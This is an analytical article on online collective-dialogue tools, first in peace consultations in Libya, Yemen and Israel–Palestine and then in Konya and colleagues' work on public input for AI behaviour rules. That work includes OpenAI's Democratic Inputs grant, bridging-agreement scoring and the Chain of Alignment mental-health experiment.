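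Speaking out can be dangerous in Libya. In 2019 masked men abducted the parliamentarian Seham Sergiwa after she had mildly criticised a general's forces on television, Williams told Costa. In November 2020, during the UN's political talks, attackers shot dead the activist Hanan al-Barassi. Remesh hides participants' names from each other, and Wählisch and Kufus say their dialogues stored no phone numbers or internet addresses. Anonymity seems to help people say things that would be risky under their own names. In the Guatemalan dialogues, about 70 per cent said they feared prosecution or persecution for speaking out against corruption.

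But anonymity makes it hard for organisers to tell whether an armed group has sent its supporters. CMI recommends verification systems, which require information that participants may want to withhold. Recruiting through trusted organisations, as in Yemen, reduces the problem but mainly reaches people those organisations already know.

Altiok also argues that the dialogues reproduce colonial relations between rich and poor countries. In Libya, a foreign official asked the questions, and an American company's system in New York processed the answers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) similarly warns that assumptions built into such tools could repeat past mistakes. Wählisch and Kufus accept that reliance on a private company limits how far peacebuilders can adapt the software. Shared control might fix this, though better encryption would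 not. In the ALLMEP project, Israelis and Palestinians jointly reviewed the questions, the final statements and the results.

### Being heard and having a say

Williams believes that a more inclusive peace is more likely to last. Luqman made a similar argument about Yemen, where she saw exclusion as the main threat to the peace process. This is plausible, because groups with no stake in an agreement have less reason to keep it. But a consultation only informs the mediator. The participants cannot stop a deal they dislike, and the armed parties can ignore what they said.

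Publishing the answers, as Williams did, makes them harder to ignore. The ALLMEP participants had more control because they decided which statements went out in their name, but they had no control over the leaders they addressed. One of their demands was for civil society to join diplomatic discussions, which no dialogue had enabled them to do.

Consultation can do harm if people expect too much from it. CMI warns that it can raise false hopes and that participants may reject outcomes they did not help to shape, and advises organisers to show how contributions influenced the result. Wählisch and Kufus add that leaders can use dialogues for show, and call for formal links between dialogues and the bodies that make decisions. For example, negotiators could promise in advance to respond publicly to any proposal with majority support in every group.

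No one has shown that these dialogues make peace more likely. In its award entry, DPPA calls giving the public a voice at the negotiating table "proven effective", but its evidence is that the system could handle 1,000 people at once. Peace processes are few and differ too much to compare easily, and no one knows how the Libyan talks would have gone without the dialogues.

In a smaller test, organisers could invite more people than a dialogue can hold, choose participants at random, and later ask both those chosen and those left out whether they trust the peace process. This would show whether being heard builds trust, though not whether trust leads to peace. In another test, mediators could write down their plans before a dialogue and record afterwards what they changed.

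## From group dialogue to AI alignment

Konya was working on AI alignment before OpenAI's 2023 grant program, which is often said to have brought him to the field. On 2 December 2022 he, Lina Qiu, Michael Varga and Aviv Ovadya presented *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Varga had worked with Konya at Kent State, and Ovadya later founded the AI & Democracy Foundation, a nonprofit. Their abstract lists four settings where one agent acts for many people: governance, markets, diplomacy and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

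The Deliberative Alignment Forum, a discussion group, began meeting in March 2023, two months before OpenAI announced its grants. Over seven months, its participants included Konya, Iason Gabriel and Michiel Bakker of Google DeepMind, and Teddy Lee and Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI. Lee and Eloundou later wrote OpenAI's report on the grants. The participant list doesn't include joining dates, so it doesn't show whether Konya knew them before the program.

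### More from each vote

An AI that serves millions of people cannot ask each of them about everything. Elicitation inference, which estimates the votes that people don't cast, is Konya's way around this. The 2022 paper measures how far a set of votes stretches, for *N* people, *K* views and *n* votes collected:

Data efficiency = NK/n

NK is the number of entries in a table of every person's opinion on every view. If 1,000 people each cast 15 votes on a pool of 1,000 views, the table has a million entries but the organisers collect only 15,000 votes. Each vote then stands for about 67 entries. With 10,000 people and 10,000 views, still at 15 votes each, each vote stands for about 667. In the 2019 test on online workers, the ratio was about 10 entries per vote, counting only agreement votes.

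If each person casts 15 votes, the number of people cancels out and the efficiency is K/15. Konya and colleagues report two ways of sampling votes that keep the number needed per person constant as the numbers of people and views grow. A participant in a national dialogue would then cast no more votes than one in a small dialogue.

Their model, STUMP, combines a language model with the kind of pattern-finding used in the 2019 test, so it can apply what it learns from one sample, subject or language to another. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives its reported accuracy as 75 to 80 per cent. Accuracy matters more than NK/n, because NK/n counts every entry the program fills in, right or wrong. The votes cover 1.5 per cent of the table in the smaller example and 0.15 per cent in the larger one, and the program estimates the rest.

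### Democratic Inputs to AI

On 25 May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit arm launched *Democratic inputs to AI*, a program offering ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of choosing the rules for AI behaviour, within legal limits. Applications closed on 24 June. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, release its code and publish a report by 20 October. OpenAI did not intend the results to bind it, "at least for now", and cared more about better processes than about the particular answers.

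OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of employees and outside experts picked ten teams, including one made up of Konya, Ovadya, the peacebuilding scholar Lisa Schirch and the pollster Colin Irwin.

Ovadya had a role in both the program and Konya's team. At an event that OpenAI recorded as *Collective Alignment* (2024), the host introduced Ovadya as one of the program's mentors or advisers, and Ovadya mentioned reviewing all the applications. It isn't clear whether Ovadya had already joined Konya's team by then or had any say in choosing it.

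The team designed a five-step process for writing policies that reflect informed public will, meaning what people want once they have learned about an issue and considered each other's views. They modeled it partly on peace negotiations.

1. Between 250 and 300 people join a collective dialogue. They learn about the issue, discuss its trade-offs and suggest what the AI should do.
2. The software selects the answers with the highest bridging agreement. GPT-4, a language model, drafts 30 to 40 policy clauses from them, and the organisers keep 7 to 15.
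3. Experts suggest corrections, and the organisers revise the draft.
4. A second group of 250 to 300 people comments on the new version and gives reasons for and against it. The organisers revise it again.
5. About 1,000 people read the policy and the main reasons on each side, then vote on each clause and on the whole. GPT-4 also compares the clauses with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

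To help the organisers choose in step 2, the software matches each clause with the public answer that best supports it. It scores that support by multiplying how strongly the answer implies the clause, from 0 to 1, by the answer's bridging agreement. A clause about linking to reputable medical sources scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The organisers see the answer beside the clause, so they can check that GPT-4 did not invent the idea.

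In step 3, doctors noticed that the draft on medical advice relied on "trusted sources" without defining them. The organisers added a ranking that puts medical societies' guidelines first and individual doctors' opinions last.

### How a less popular answer can win

An answer's bridging agreement is its score in the group that agrees with it least. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the shares who agree in each group, then:

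Bridging agreement = min(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ)

Suppose three age groups of equal size vote on two answers.

| | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Overall | Bridging agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 90% | 85% | 40% | 72% | 40% |
| Answer B | 60% | 62% | 58% | 60% | 58% |

A majority vote favours A, but bridging agreement ranks B first because most people in every group can accept it.

The rule ignores group size and ranks each opinion by its level of agreement in the group that agrees with it least. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans who all agree on one set of issues and 100 Democrats who all agree on another. If one Republican and one Democrat share an opinion that nobody else holds, it has 1 per cent agreement in each party. Every other opinion has zero in one of the parties, so the opinion of two people out of 200 comes first. In Konya's process the public would presumably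 vote down such a clause at the end, but that vote cannot bring back the answers the software passed over.

In the project's report, Konya and colleagues concede the weakness and offer a more flexible formula. It takes a weighted average of the groups' agreement, with two settings. One, α, controls how much extra weight goes to the groups that agree least, and the other, β, controls how far a group's size counts:

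Weight of group *j* = e^(α(*b* − *a*ⱼ)) × *s*ⱼ^β

Here *b* is the answer's bridging agreement and *s*ⱼ is the group's share of the population. With α at 0 and β at 1, the formula gives ordinary overall agreement. As α grows very large with β at 0, it approaches bridging agreement. In the example above, A wins 61 to 60 when α is 2, and B wins 60 to 55 when α is 3. The mathematics doesn't determine which setting is fair, and Konya and colleagues leave the choice open.

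### Three runs with the American public

The team ran the process three times in the United States. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000, which covers recruiting and paying participants but not the organisers' time.

| Guidelines on | Participants | Cost | Overall support | Lowest group support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
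| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

The team chose vaccines to test the process on a politically divisive subject. Republicans were the least supportive group, at 72 per cent, compared with 87 per cent of Democrats. One clause, which had 77 per cent support, tells the AI to favour medical journals over drug companies when the two disagree.

The true figures are probably lower. Only 26 per cent of the people who voted on the medical guidelines were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52 per cent in a national survey by the Pew Research Center. Support for the guidelines was 54 per cent among the concerned and 87 per cent among the excited. Reweighting the sample to match Pew's lowers overall support from 75 per cent to about 66. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated support by up to 10 points.

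GPT-4 found no conflicts with human rights, but this is weak reassurance because it judged that 73 to 87 per cent of its comparisons were between unrelated items. Participants became more likely to support a policy after voting on its clauses one by one. The team calls this basic evidence of deliberation, but there was no comparison group, so the change could equally show that people come to like a document they have spent time on.

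### What the organisers decide and what votes cannot show

The organisers had a lot of influence over the result. They wrote the teaching material and the questions, found experts through their own contacts, discarded most of GPT-4's clauses and decided how to act on criticism. Konya and colleagues accept that a biased organiser could damage the process. They propose standard procedures, more automation, oversight of the organisers and greater openness. These would make bias easier to spot, though a standard procedure can itself be biased. To test the organisers' influence, two teams could run the process separately on the same question. If their policies differed much, the organisers' choices would be shaping what is presented as the public's will.

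A search for consensus can also miss the hardest disputes. Konya and colleagues reply that organisers can switch to another measure, such as a plain approval vote, when a decision is needed and no common ground exists. That would produce a decision, but organisers could no longer claim that it bridged a divide.

Some disputes don't follow demographic lines. OpenAI reported that in every session a small group felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Bridging agreement protects only the groups that the organisers compare. If these people were spread thinly across ages, religions and parties, their objection would barely lower any group's score.

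Approval also doesn't measure quality. The clause on medical journals treats them as an alternative to drug companies, although drug companies run many of the trials that journals publish. The doctors' ranking of sources clearly made the medical guidelines more precise, but it got 64 per cent support, among the lowest of any clause. Konya and colleagues say that the process has no objective test of quality and suggest some, such as checking whether different readers apply a clause in the same way. They add that many existing ways of making decisions have far more limitations. This is fair if the alternative is a few employees writing the rules in private, but it doesn't show that the public's rules are better.

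### The will of humanity

In December 2023, Konya and seven named co-authors, with the forum, set out the larger aim in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*.

1. Humanity should keep and expand its ability to choose its own future.
2. A powerful system's target is the range of futures it tries to bring about, so whoever sets one target for all such systems largely chooses humanity's future.
3. Humanity itself must therefore set that target.
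4. The "will of humanity" is the full set of people's considered preferences about possible futures, the ones they would act on. Any other target risks taking the choice away from them.

Konya and colleagues represent this will as a table with a row for each person and a column for each item describing a possible future, the same kind of table that elicitation inference fills in. They want the target to depend on whom a system affects, so a town council should answer to the people it affects and a superintelligence to everyone.

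They leave open how to combine conflicting wills, though the argument depends on it. If half of humanity wants a future that the other half rejects, the table records both preferences, but the rule for combining them determines which prevails. Somebody has to pick that rule, so the will of humanity narrows the choice of target without settling it.

Revel and Pénigaud go further, arguing that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it, so every result is one reasonable picture among several. They would use these pictures to help a society understand itself, but not to make binding decisions. Konya's project is compatible with that view as long as its results are advisory, but it becomes harder to defend once a signal of humanity's will is supposed to steer a powerful AI.

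*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) discusses the OpenAI project directly. Lazar and Manuali suspect that statements written by language models may win agreement by being vague enough to hide disagreement, and that participants compromise easily because little is at stake. They also argue that people who lose have no good reason to accept a result from a model nobody can inspect. They would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions and use them to help citizens find information and hold leaders to account.

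The results partly support the charge of vagueness. A clause telling the AI to refer people to a medical professional had 94 per cent support, while one saying what to do when the evidence on a vaccine conflicts had 64 per cent. The low stakes are also a serious problem, because participants earned $12 to $15 an hour and knew the policy might never take effect. The objection about inspection is weaker here, because GPT-4 only drafted clauses. The final text was put to a vote of 1,000 people, and those who were outvoted can at least see the count.

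Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make a different criticism in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They say that platforms built on votes, including Remesh, can miss the reasoning behind people's opinions. Their Habermas Machine reads each person's written opinion, drafts many group statements and predicts how everyone would rank them. Participants then criticise the top-ranked statement and the system revises it. In experiments with small groups, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But it relies on language models even more heavily than Konya's process does, and Tessler and colleagues accept that the models' opacity can undermine its legitimacy.

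### Separating goals from rules

A person voting on a rule for a chatbot has to decide what outcome they want and predict what the rule will do. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) splits these tasks between the public, who set objectives, and experts, who write the rules most likely to achieve them.

They tried this on three kinds of mental health question, sorted by the risk to the user. For each kind, about 300 Americans suggested objectives in one dialogue, seven mental health experts refined the wording, and about 300 Americans voted on the objectives in another dialogue. One objective was that a user at high risk should avoid impulsive actions. To support this objective, the experts had the chatbot avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to leave a partner.

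A language model then grades a chatbot's response on each rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it. The program averages the grades, giving more weight to rules that the experts thought would help more:

Score = Σ(grade × weight) / Σ(weight)

A response that follows a rule of weight 0.6 and breaks one of weight 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. On 65 test responses, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the experts' judgement of how well each response served the objectives. Leaving out the weights barely changed the correlation. A developer could use such scores to train a model, to block bad answers or to check a model before release.

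Between 96 and 98 per cent of participants supported the objectives, and support was at least 92 per cent in every group. Konya and colleagues contrast this with 76 per cent for a mental health policy from the earlier process, and suspect that separating goals from predictions explains the difference. But in the 2023 report, 76 per cent is the support for one clause about mental health crises, so Konya and colleagues seem to be comparing whole lists of objectives with a single instruction. Hardly anyone would oppose an objective such as helping a distressed person avoid impulsive actions. The public did not vote on the rules, which now contain the harder choices.

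### Whether the labs used it

In January 2024, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. That April, Teddy Lee said the team was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into its development and deployment processes, but did not say which ones. Lee also described the Konya team's idea of requiring a minimum level of support in every demographic group.

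At the same event, Lee outlined a project in which the public would choose outcomes for chatbots' answers on mental health and experts would then draft the behaviour. *Chain of Alignment*, which came out seven months later, uses the same method on the same subject. The two are probably connected, since Kevin Feng, a doctoral student at the University of Washington who spoke alongside Lee, co-wrote the paper. However, none of its authors lists OpenAI as an employer.

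There is no public evidence that OpenAI or any other lab trained a model on the three sets of guidelines or on the mental health objectives. Anthropic ran a comparable experiment in which the public helped write principles for its model, but Feng said the company used Polis, a rival platform.

Konya also used bridging agreement and GPT-4 drafting in the 2024 dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, which he and his colleagues wrote up in 2025. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, a September 2026 paper by other researchers on evaluating estimates of people's preferences, cites two of his earlier works, the 2022 paper on elicitation inference and *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*.
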